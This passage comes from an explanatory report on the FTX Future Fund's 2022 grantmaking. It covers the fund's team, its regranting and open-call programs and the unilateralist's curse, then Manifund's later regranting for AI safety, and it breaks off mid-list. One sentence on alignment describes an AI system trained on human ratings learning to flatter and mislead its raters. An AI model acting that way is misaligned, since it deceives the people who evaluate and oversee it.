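# The FTX Future Fund's grantmaking model and its AI safety grants in 2022

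## What was the FTX Future Fund, and who ran it?

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on February 28, 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied most of the money. In its first four months, the fund committed about $132 million, including grants chosen by outsiders, and made more grants in artificial intelligence than in any other field.

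### The ideas behind it

The people who ran the fund came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. It took shape around Oxford from 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruists also ask which job lets a person do the most good. One popular answer in the early 2010s was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the pay.

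Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be an enormous number of them, and that choices made today can affect their lives. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Critics mostly dispute the claim about influence, because nobody can check a forecast of effects thousands of years away. Some also deny that people alive now owe anything to people who may never exist.

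Many longtermists respond to the worry about influence by focusing on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it certainly changes the far future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. These are Ord's own judgements, and no data could settle them, but such a ranking helps explain why longtermist funders put AI and pandemics among their top priorities.

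AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This is difficult because, for example, a system trained to earn good marks from human raters may learn to flatter and mislead them when that earns better marks. In 2022 the field depended heavily on philanthropy, especially on Open Philanthropy, then the largest longtermist funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

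### Bankman-Fried, FTX and Alameda

Bankman-Fried, born in 1992, studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. While he was there, MacAskill met him for lunch and made the case for earning to give. Bankman-Fried took it up, first as a trader at the Wall Street firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies on its own account. In 2019 he co-founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded with one another. It was once the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world, according to Investment Executive's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

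Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, an exchange that held its customers' money, and Alameda, a trading firm that was meant to trade with its own, which was safe only if he kept the two apart. He promised customers that their deposits would stay secure and be used only for their trades on FTX, then moved the money to Alameda, according to the account of the court case in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). Prosecutors said he moved $8 billion and used it to cover Alameda's losses, according to Idaho Business Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026).

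The public knew none of this in February 2022. In its list of billionaires that spring, *Forbes* valued his fortune at $24 billion, most of it in FTX shares and cryptocurrency.

The FTX Foundation was the charitable side of the business. It had begun in 2021 with a climate programme and a fellowship that brought effective altruists to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. In February 2022 it added FTX Community, for global poverty, animal welfare and outreach, and the Future Fund, for the long term. Bankman-Fried was the main donor. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund*, named three others who had made major contributions:

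- Caroline Ellison, co-chief executive of Alameda
- Gary Wang, co-founder and chief technology officer of FTX
- Nishad Singh, head of engineering at FTX

All four donors held senior posts in the same two companies, FTX and Alameda, so a failure at either would inevitably affect the foundation. Ellison, Wang and Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud charges and testified against Bankman-Fried. The announcement described his career as trader and then founder of FTX, without mentioning Alameda.

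### The launch

The fund launched with a plan to distribute at least $100 million in 2022. The team wrote that it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion that year if it found enough outstanding opportunities. This tenfold range suggests the team knew little in advance about how many good projects it would find.

The fund started several programs on the same day. One was an open call, a single public round in which people could apply for money until March 21. The fund had also invited a first group of outside grantmakers and was taking applications from others who wanted to join them. It also offered a prize for new project ideas, with a deadline a week away.

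The fund's terms were loose by the standards of philanthropy. Beckstead and his colleagues would fund companies as well as charities, set no upper limit on requests, and promised to ask only for the information they needed and to answer quickly. Individuals could apply in their own name. Academics could too, but the fund capped a university's indirect costs (overhead) at 10% of the direct costs, a rule it copied from Open Philanthropy.

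The fund looks very new in the comments under the announcement. One applicant's university needed a postal address for the foundation to process the paperwork, and Beckstead gave one in Berkeley, California. Another applicant, from the University of California, Berkeley, asked for the foundation's full name and its charitable status in the Bahamas.

### The team

Four people ran the fund at its launch. Its minimum target for the year averaged $25 million per person, and its upper figure $250 million per person.

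**Nick Beckstead**, the chief executive, was the experienced grantmaker among them. In his doctoral thesis in philosophy at Rutgers, he argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, an early book-length case for what people now call longtermism. He then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and for years at Open Philanthropy. After the fund closed, he co-founded the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI legislation.

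**Leopold Aschenbrenner** had graduated from Columbia University in 2021, aged 19, and done research on economic growth and existential risk. He had also won a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen called him "a driving force" behind the new fund. Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI's alignment staff, left in 2024, published the widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*, and started an investment fund of the same name.

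**William MacAskill**, the Oxford philosopher who had talked to Bankman-Fried about earning to give, was by then the best-known public advocate of effective altruism. His book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in August 2022, midway through the fund's existence. He has since moved to Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

**Ketan Ramakrishnan** came from moral philosophy and law, and went on to teach at Yale Law School.

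**Avital Balwit** had joined from the Future of Humanity Institute by the end of June. She later became chief of staff to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

No one on the team was a specialist responsible for a single field. Large foundations usually appoint program officers, who each learn one area in depth and look for grants in it. Beckstead and colleagues decided against this, partly because they did not know how many good projects they would find in any one area and wanted to explore before specialising. The drawback was that the fund had to rely on other people's expertise. In June the team thanked outside reviewers, regrantors and colleagues at Open Philanthropy on whom it said it relied extensively.

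### What the fund wanted to pay for

The fund sorted its giving under ten areas of interest, which appear in full in the figures that Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) published in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*:

- Artificial intelligence, chiefly its safe development
- Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe: preventing the worst pandemics, and helping civilisation rebuild after a disaster
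- Epistemic institutions, such as forecasting groups and surveys of experts, which help a society find out what is true
- Values and reflective processes, or how humanity works out what it ought to aim for
- Economic growth
- Great power relations, above all the avoidance of war between the strongest states
- Space governance
- Empowering exceptional people, for instance through searches for talented students
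- Effective altruism itself
- Research that can help us improve, meaning studies to guide the fund's own choices

A residual category, "other", took what did not fit.

When a reader asked about the order of the areas, Beckstead replied that the website did not rank them and that "there's internal disagreement about the order of priority". He said the team's interest in neglected existential risks such as AI and pandemics was more robust than its interest in economic growth, which the reader had found an odd choice for effective altruists. When asked why the mission mentioned only humanity, he said the team also considered animals morally important, but thought the course of human civilisation was the main thing it could influence for the benefit of both humans and animals.

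Readers also wondered what the fund would add. Open Philanthropy already worked on AI and pandemics, and one commenter had the impression that it had more money than projects to spend it on. Beckstead mostly conceded the overlap, calling the fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and its worldview very similar. He hoped the fund would differ in method, and that new ways of finding projects would bring about some that would not have happened otherwise. The case for the fund rests largely on this claim, because a second longtermist fund that only paid sooner for projects Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway would have added little beyond speed.

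### Scalable projects and decisive tests

The fund's own writing repeatedly refers to "massively scalable" projects, which Beckstead and colleagues defined as projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Such projects appealed to the fund because a small staff could give away large sums through only a few grants. To give away $1 billion, a staff of four would have to approve 20,000 grants of $50,000, but only ten grants of $100 million. The application form therefore asked how much money a year a project could use at its maximum scale, though at least one applicant could not interpret the question.

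The phrase caused a misunderstanding that the team corrected in June. Some applicants had asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. Beckstead and colleagues wanted projects that started no larger than necessary, showed signs of traction, and could then expand without losing too much cost-effectiveness. They gave the Atlas Fellowship, which awarded scholarships to promising high school students, as a clear example.

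The other phrase is "bold and decisive tests" of funding models, which the team called its primary goal for 2022. It treated the year's grants partly as an experiment in grantmaking. A small or half-hearted trial that fails teaches little, because its size might have caused the failure. The team therefore meant to try each method at a large scale and to make applying fast and easy, so that bureaucracy would not explain a poor result. It wrote down beforehand that it would continue or expand methods that worked, and that a bold failure would be grounds for trying something entirely different. If the methods that let outsiders choose projects had disappointing results, the team would shift towards choosing projects itself.

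Tests like these might not have been decisive. In June the team was tracking how cost-effective each method was, how much staff time it took, how far it could scale, and whether it turned up grants the staff would otherwise have missed. Staff time is easy to count, but the team judged the rest from its own impressions a few weeks or months after the money went out. Beckstead and colleagues said they were working on a standard process for estimating cost-effectiveness.

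Parker Whitfill, a commenter on the update, proposed a stricter way to evaluate the grants. The fund could score applications and later compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, or it could approve some grants at random. Either design would require someone to assess both the funded and the rejected projects a few years later, but the fund lasted eight and a half months.

### Four ways of finding grants

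The team planned to test four funding models.

Through **regranting**, the fund gave outside people, called regrantors, budgets for recommending grants. The fund screened these grants before paying them. It hoped the regrantors would know of people and projects its staff had never heard of.

**The open call** worked through publicity: describe a broad range of projects the fund would like to see, and let anyone apply.

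**Prizes** would reward work people had already produced. In February the team had only a rough idea of how to run them and hoped to start later in the year.

**Recruiting founders** reversed the usual direction. The fund would decide which project ought to exist and then go looking for someone to build it.

The team tested regranting and the open call first because both could start quickly and, if they worked, would produce many grants for little staff time. They also let outsiders cover the staff's blind spots. Alongside these tests, the staff made grants themselves when they came across something they thought worth funding, much as Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy.

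The plan to recruit founders was the least developed, but Beckstead and colleagues thought it might well become their main focus for the year. They were considering workshops, direct headhunting, and incubating projects inside the fund. Each would have required them to decide which projects mattered most, which they were otherwise putting off. A fund has to pick one idea when it hires a founder, but not when it publishes a long list of ideas and waits for applicants.

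By June the team had more reason to try it. The open call had attracted fewer founders of new projects than they had hoped, and under the rule they had set in February, such a result favoured a more active role for the funder. Beckstead and colleagues reported that they had "started planning and recruiting for a funder-initiated start-up", and listed experiments in recruiting founders among their priorities for the rest of the year. Four months in, the method that might have become the fund's main work was still at the planning stage, and the fund had a little over four months left.

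### The end

In the second week of November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange could not pay them. The whole Future Fund team resigned on November 10, writing that it could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses that had funded its work. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In November 2023, a federal jury in Manhattan found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven felony charges, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan rejected a separate request for a new trial in April 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On appeal, Bankman-Fried mainly argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and would eventually have allowed everyone to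 be repaid in full. One of them, a stake in Anthropic, proved lucrative after the collapse and helped to repay customers, as the newsletter writer Molly White notes. The appeals court upheld the conviction on June 12, 2026. It held that he had defrauded customers the moment he transferred their money to Alameda, however firmly he believed he could return it, ABC News reported. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case and to consider whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026.

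## How did the regranting program work?

Regrantors chose the projects. The fund's staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, usually made a decision within 72 hours, and paid the money. The Future Fund reported that by mid-June 2022 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments, worth about $31 million.

### One grant from start to finish

Braden Leach, a law student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor came across the paper, thought it promising, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity full time. Leach had a pending offer from a law firm and had to decide soon. The regrantor recommended a grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach took it instead of the law firm job. The grant provided $175,000 for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

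The staff could decide in a day because the regrantor had already found Leach, read the paper and judged it. They mainly had to look for problems. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, listed what happened between a recommendation and a typical payment:

1. A staff member screened the proposal for red flags.
2. If it needed more thought, colleagues discussed it in Slack channels set up for the purpose. They considered legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other effective altruist grantmakers, and harm to the community.
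3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
4. A second staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone reviewed it independently and gave the final approval.

Staff checked regrantors' proposals mainly for potential harm. They might suggest improvements, which the regrantor could ignore. They largely left it to the regrantor to judge whether the project was worth the money.

The staff also checked for conflicts of interest. When the program opened, one reader worried that regrantors would not be allowed to fund people they knew, which would have ruled out several of that reader's most promising grants. Aschenbrenner replied that regrantors could fund acquaintances, since they were useful partly because they knew many people. They had to disclose any conflict, and the fund could then refuse the grant. The exchange appears below the launch post by Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022),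 *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*.

### The design and the reasons for it

The team designed the core of the program in early January 2022, started a pilot with about 20 people in late February, and expanded to more than 100 regrantors in early April. The team also took on more than 60 grant recommenders, who had no budget but could suggest grants through a short form and got some deference from the staff. The team wanted to try more than one version of the idea. The pilot gave the team time to find problems while the program was small. Beckstead wrote that much of the work before April was talking to people with an interest in the program and adjusting it to reduce the risks.

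The fund set aside over $100 million for regrantors' budgets. Each budget was between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with more of them near the bottom of the range, and the fund gave more to regrantors when it wanted to see more of their work. Starting with small budgets and adding to them later limits the damage from choosing the wrong person, and it meant the fund did not have to know in advance who would be good at regranting.

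The fund favoured regrantors with ideas its staff were likely to miss. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead leaned towards people who did not already have easy access to money, and warned that the list would not be a "who's who" of effective altruism. Anyone could ask to join, but they first had to recommend at least one grant, which gave the staff a sample of their judgement. The fund was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things.

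The fund filled some places in the program at random. Beckstead's reasons were fairness and lower "expressive stakes", by which he seems to have meant that people would read less into the result. Someone who may simply have lost a draw can't conclude that the staff preferred somebody else, as they could if the staff had picked everyone. In June the team reported less drama over places and budgets than it had expected, which it attributed partly to the random selection.

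Regrantors' pay depended on the volume and quality of their grants, and part of it depended on whether the fund later chose to support the projects they had started. This rewarded them for finding good projects early and gave them a reason to care what happened after the grant was made. But paying for volume encourages spending, and paying for the fund's later support encourages regrantors to guess what the staff will like, even though the program existed to find projects the staff would overlook.

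The regrantors' budgets expired after six months, at the end of September, when the team planned to evaluate the program and decide whether to continue it. The deadline also gave regrantors with other jobs a reason to act.

Regrantors came up with their own ideas, dealt with the recipients and were responsible for the quality of their work, while the fund did little beyond screening and paying for grants. They were not employees and could not speak for the fund. With this division of labour, a handful of staff could hope to oversee more than 100 grantmakers.

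### What had happened by mid-June

Most of the money went to a few large grants. Of the 168 grants, 11 were for $500,000 or more and came to about $23 million, roughly three-quarters of the total. Another 110 were for less than $50,000 and came to about $2 million. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. A mid-sized grant of $150,000 paid for a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had directed Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. One of the largest grants was $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters.

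About two-fifths of the way through the six months, regrantors had used less than a third of the money set aside for them. More than half had made no grants, while others had spent their whole budgets and received more. Idle regrantors cost a fund little because their money stays unspent, but they left the program with far fewer independent judges than it had regrantors.

The team graded the program against seven hopes it had held at the start. It judged that the program had done better than expected at finding new opportunities through regrantors and at avoiding waste, harmful grants and quarrels. It saw promising signs of new projects and new people, but thought it was too early to tell. The team had also hoped the program wouldn't take a huge amount of staff time, and judged that it had met expectations on this.

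The staff thought that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make even without deferring much to the regrantor, which shows that the staff and the regrantors mostly agreed. But the fund might not have made many of these grants without the program, because the staff believed they would otherwise have missed a majority of the regrants. The other fifth of the money, about $6 million, went to grants where the regrantor's judgement may have replaced the staff's, and the fund gave no separate assessment of those. Eleven grants took three-quarters of the money, so the 80% figure depends heavily on what the staff thought of about a dozen proposals.

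Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The average regrant was less than half the size of the average open-call grant, so the staff spent under a quarter as much time on each one. For the open call, they had to read more than 1,700 applications, and they rejected nearly all of them. They expected regranting to take even less staff time per dollar in the future, since much of the time had gone into setting it up.

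This comparison counts only the time of the fund's own staff. When a reader asked whether a similar estimate included regrantors' hours, another commenter replied that an open call presumably takes applicants much more time. The fund did not answer in the thread. A full count would include the hours of both the regrantors and the some 1,600 unsuccessful open-call applicants, and might well still favour regranting.

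All these judgements were the team's early impressions, formed before it had any outcome data. When the team wrote that regrants seemed about as good as the fund's other grants, it was comparing how well it expected each to turn out.

Whitfill, the commenter who wanted a stricter evaluation of the grants, pointed out that the fund could use the randomness among its regrantors for a stronger test of whether certain kinds of grantmaker cause better grants. Economists do something similar with courts that assign judges by chance, comparing what later happens to defendants who drew strict and lenient judges. The parallel is imperfect, because judges do not choose their cases and regrantors chose their projects. A cleaner test would have compared people randomly given a budget with similar people given only the recommendation form, looking at what each group had brought about a few years later.

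Nobody seems to have made either comparison. The team had planned a more systematic review for October but had not published one when it resigned in November.

### Local knowledge and the unilateralist's curse

The case for regranting is that people often know who in their field does good work, who might leave a job for the right project, and who needs money but would never think of asking a foundation. A small staff cannot learn all this itself. Having many judges also gives an unusual project several chances to find a supporter.

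The main theoretical objection to regranting is the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the term for situations in which any one of several people can act alone and the consequences fall on everyone. The most optimistic person then decides, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly overestimates the benefits. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

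The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or systematically biased. Suppose each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, a project has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one would go ahead about 50% of the time.

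The table gives the chance that a harmful project gets a grant, assuming that each regrantor who sees it has a 5% chance of wrongly liking it and that the fund's staff would reject nine out of ten such projects.

| Regrantors who see it | No screening | Staff decide once and stick to it | Staff decide afresh each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
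| 100 | 99% | 9.9% | 39% |

Staff screening stops most of the harmful projects that some regrantor likes. If the staff also remember what they have rejected, the risk of funding a harmful project stays at or below 10%, however many regrantors the founder approaches. If they don't, a persistent founder can keep trying until a regrantor and the staff both make a mistake.

The screening would offer less protection if staff and regrantors made the same mistakes, which is quite possible among people who share friends and a philosophy. It also let through projects that were merely a poor use of money, because staff deferred to regrantors on that question. I think this was a reasonable trade, since a useless project usually wastes only its grant, while a harmful one can do much greater damage to other people.

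Rejecting a project at one fund does not stop other funders from supporting it either. The essay *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* describes grants that a central grantmaker rejected, and notes that other funders often do not think to ask whether a project has already been turned down. A founder can therefore move from funder to funder, as they might from regrantor to regrantor.

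The same formula also supports regranting. If each regrantor has a 30% chance of recognising a good project, a project seen by five of them has an 83% chance of finding a supporter. More judges mean fewer missed opportunities but also more mistakes. Commenters on *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about which effect matters more. One raised the curse as a reason for caution about spreading decisions out. Another replied that a central funder's failures to support good projects count too, and that it is not obvious which problem is larger. A third suggested that a central team screen out clearly bad projects and let many grantmakers decide on the rest, which is close to what the Future Fund did. A fourth argued that the curse is more dangerous in AI safety and biosecurity, both of which the Future Fund's regrantors could fund, and wanted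 more grantmakers only in fields such as global health.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as sharing information before acting, or setting a higher bar for acting when many others could act too. They concede that it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed such advice, since dissenters brought about much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that lawsuits, loyalty and the loss of funding already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule against it would mostly slow down useful work. A commenter replies that some new technologies could do irreversible worldwide damage, which makes past experience a poor guide.

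Most of the regrants, such as a student stipend or a memoir, might have turned out to be a waste but were unlikely to do lasting damage. A light check on everything and a longer discussion of the few dangerous cases suits grants like these. The fund reported seeing few proposals that looked harmful. It also admitted that it might have turned down some worthwhile ones because it was unsure about their risks.

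### Should the names have been public?

Four days after the launch, Aschenbrenner told a reader that the fund did not plan to publish the list of regrantors. In July, another reader asked for the email addresses of all regrantors interested in a particular field.

Jeff Kaufman, a commenter on the June update, guessed that a public list would overwhelm regrantors with requests and turn them into ordinary grantmakers who sort applications, when the idea was to use what they already knew. Ryan Carey added that people could easily game a public list, and that it would leave the fund exposed to individual regrantors who supported harmful projects on their own. The table above shows why this matters, since a founder who might reach one or two regrantors when the names are secret could try them all with a published list.

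Another commenter, Gavin, imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's entire blog to design a project that regrantor could not resist. He also worried that regrantors would face flattery and that any new acquaintance might be after money. A former grantmaker had told him they left partly because of the amount of sucking up. Linch, another commenter, shared the fear but doubted that money was much worse than the other things people in effective altruism want from one another, such as jobs, prestige or introductions. Gavin thought it was worse, because listening to applicants is a grantmaker's job.

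Gavin named several drawbacks of secrecy: nepotism, weak accountability, and an incentive to spend time at the right parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. He still thought publicity had greater drawbacks. But he noted that the open call had balanced the private regrantors by letting outsiders apply for funding, and he asked what would replace it.

By then the fund had discontinued its public form for recommending grants. Its open call had ended in March, and the team had no plans for another in the next few months. Someone with a good idea but no connections had to hope that a regrantor would notice them. In October a reader asked under the launch post whether people could approach regrantors, suspecting that they couldn't because the list was secret, but got no reply there.

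Gavin suggested a compromise in which a regrantor would publish an anonymous post describing what they were looking for, with an application form. Clearer Thinking, an organisation backed by the fund that makes tools for better reasoning, went further and invited applications under its own name. It evaluated more than 630 proposals and chose 37 finalists. Its staff found several promising projects they had not known about, including one to estimate the risk from very large volcanic eruptions. FTX collapsed the same week they wrote up what they had learned. The leaders of the volcano project later confirmed that they had not received the money.

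I think the fund had good reasons to keep regrantors' names private during a six-month trial, but weaker reasons once it had closed the other ways to seek funding. It could have published each regrantor's choices under a number or pseudonym. Outsiders could then have checked whether a regrantor kept choosing the same kind of project, though they could not have spotted grants to friends.

### Manifund and the later use of the model

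In July 2023 the nonprofit Manifund revived regranting and made the regrantors' names public. Its founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million through a regrantor. Manifund started with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. In its launch post, Manifund credited the Future Fund with inventing the model and distributing about $100 million over six months. That figure matches the amount the fund had set aside, but the last total the fund published for its regrantors was $31 million.

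Manifund publishes the recipient and size of every grant, the regrantor's name and the reasons for the decision. Anyone can post a project on its website and request funding, and donors can choose which regrantors to back. Manifund's staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission, and it can veto any grant. It applies a stricter standard when regrantors have a role in the project, and generally does not let them pay their own salaries. Manifund did not pay regrantors at first. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives and looked bad, and postponed deciding whether Manifund should pay its own.

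Because Manifund's regranting was public, outsiders could criticize its choice of regrantors. A commenter objected that Chen's girlfriend, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had a $50,000 budget. Chen replied that they had since married, that she worked on the website as a programmer, and that both of them needed to make real grants to build a good product. He invited readers to judge the grants for themselves. The critic still found the arrangement a little odd but thought the explanation helped. The Future Fund's secrecy had spared it this kind of complaint, since outsiders would have had little chance of finding out if a regrantor was related to a staff member.

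Publicity also limits what regrantors can fund, and Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. But the fear of flattery may have been exaggerated, at least for small budgets. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker recalled that people treated him only slightly differently while he was giving away $50,000.

Becker had expected his large professional network to be his advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he would have had anyway. Making offers seems to have mattered more, since three of the recipients asked for money only because he prompted them. He also doubted that a single regrantor could spend much more, because each meets a limited number of good projects and funds the best ones first. If he is right, a fund should add regrantors with small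 budgets before giving existing regrantors large budgets.

Between 2023 and mid-2026, 22 regrantors at Manifund made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to its *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, compared with roughly $185,000 at the Future Fund. For 2025, Manifund gave most regrantors at least $100,000 and asked them to spend, ideally, five hours or more a month on the work. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could often get the same projects funded in other ways.

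Some of the Future Fund's difficulties persisted at Manifund. Three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in its list of the 146 grants made in that cycle, and two others on the list gave only $100 each. About a quarter of the cycle's $2 million went to Forethought, which currently employs MacAskill, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Other funders already knew both organisations well. Two of the regrantors who supported Lightcone justified their grants by pointing out that many of the usual funders would not support it, not by claiming to have discovered it.

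Manifund's strongest evidence comes from AI safety, and its best case is Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which in 2026 received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant that funder had ever made. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the original grant as if it had bought shares, and calculates that they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than all the money its regrantors had ever had available to grant. The calculation shows that the regrantors were early to fund a group that a major funder later valued highly, but not how much safer the group's research has made AI or whether someone else would have provided the $143,000.

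Several smaller grants also came early:

- In October 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by the philosopher Robert Long. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.
- Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. It became a platform for studying the inner workings of AI models, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it.
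- Dan Hendrycks recommended $190,000 in January 2024 for a set of 3,600 questions that test whether an AI model has dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use it as their standard test.
- ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, received $38,000 from two regrantors while it was a part-time operation. It now has five full-time staff.

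Manifund chose these examples from more than 300 grants for a fundraising post. The post also lists $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, but Manifund admits that this case is less impressive because Apollo already had $2 million from larger funders. A few great successes can justify many failures in this kind of giving. But comparing regrantors with professional grantmakers would require tracking the failures too, and finding out what professionals achieved with similar sums. Manifund publishes every grant, so outsiders could at least begin such a study.

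Regranting has remained a small part of AI safety funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Manifund moved about $7 million in the first ten months of 2026, including money that did not pass through regrantors, and projects that Coefficient Giving would give about $1 billion that year. Other funders use similar arrangements on a larger scale. About 40 people hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants, which provide quick money between its main rounds. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform announced in July 2026, lets invited people make grants immediately on their own judgement. If evaluators later award money to the same project, that money first repays the budget used for the early grant.

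Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million for its own 2026 program. It also invited people with at least $50,000 to regrant their own money, with Manifund handling the contracts and payments. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists several dozen people it would like to give $50,000 each, though not all of them had agreed. Two of the people listed, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, had worked at the Future Fund.

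## What did the open call and the project ideas list produce?

The open call produced 69 grants and investments, worth about $27 million, from just over 1,700 applications. The fund also published a list of project ideas to show applicants what it wanted, but the list clearly shaped only a few of the grants. The team thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected. The team had hoped that people outside effective altruism would apply to start new projects, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the movement or working on its problems.

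The Future Fund promoted the call with a "Twitter blitz" and gave people many examples of projects they could launch.

### The list of project ideas

The fund published dozens of varied examples on its website, most a paragraph long. It wanted someone to buy coal mines and retire them, partly because a society recovering from collapse would struggle to industrialise again without fossil fuels. It wanted drills in which people rebuild key industrial technology using only the tools and knowledge that survivors of a catastrophe would have. It also wanted rivals to well-known effective altruist organisations, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, because it thought some competition might be healthy.

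For AI, the fund proposed prizes for solving alignment problems. The page has since gone offline, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recorded some of the problems. One was to reverse-engineer an entire neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Another was to build a vision system that almost never misread adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors), without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

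The fund also wanted prediction market platforms, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The platforms had to be able to win regulatory approval and wide use, and would preferably include questions about how AI would develop. In biosecurity, the fund wanted an early detection centre that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and sequence all the genetic material in them. This could catch new pathogens as well as the known ones that most existing systems look for.

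Two of the ideas led fairly directly to grants. "Expert polling for everything" was a proposal for standing panels of leading experts in many fields, who would regularly answer the questions the public argues about most. The fund gave $250,000 to launch Apollo Academic Surveys, which does roughly this.

The other idea was to have expert forecasters extend a hundred of the most important charts from the website Our World in Data by 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years. At least three groups took it up. Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company, did so through the open call, and the Swift Centre, which a regrantor had funded, made such charts as part of its work. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament with the fund's support on thirty of the website's measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, supercomputer performance and nuclear stockpiles. The overlap may have been useful, because independent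 forecasts of the same chart can be compared, though the longest-range forecasts cannot be scored until the 2120s.

The team credited the project ideas list with a major role in the Apollo and Good Judgment projects and "a couple of other cases". This was about what the team had expected.

### A competition for more ideas

On the day it launched, the fund offered $5,000 for any new idea it liked enough to add to the list. People had a week to enter, either publicly in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum or privately through a form (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Entries had to follow the format of the existing list. The fund could pay more for an exceptional idea and less for a refinement of an old one.

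Nearly 1,000 entries arrived, about twice as many as the team expected. The announcement drew more than double the comments of any other post on the forum, according to Beckstead (2022), in *Awards for the Future Fund’s Project Ideas Competition*. The team chose six winners, three of them on AI:

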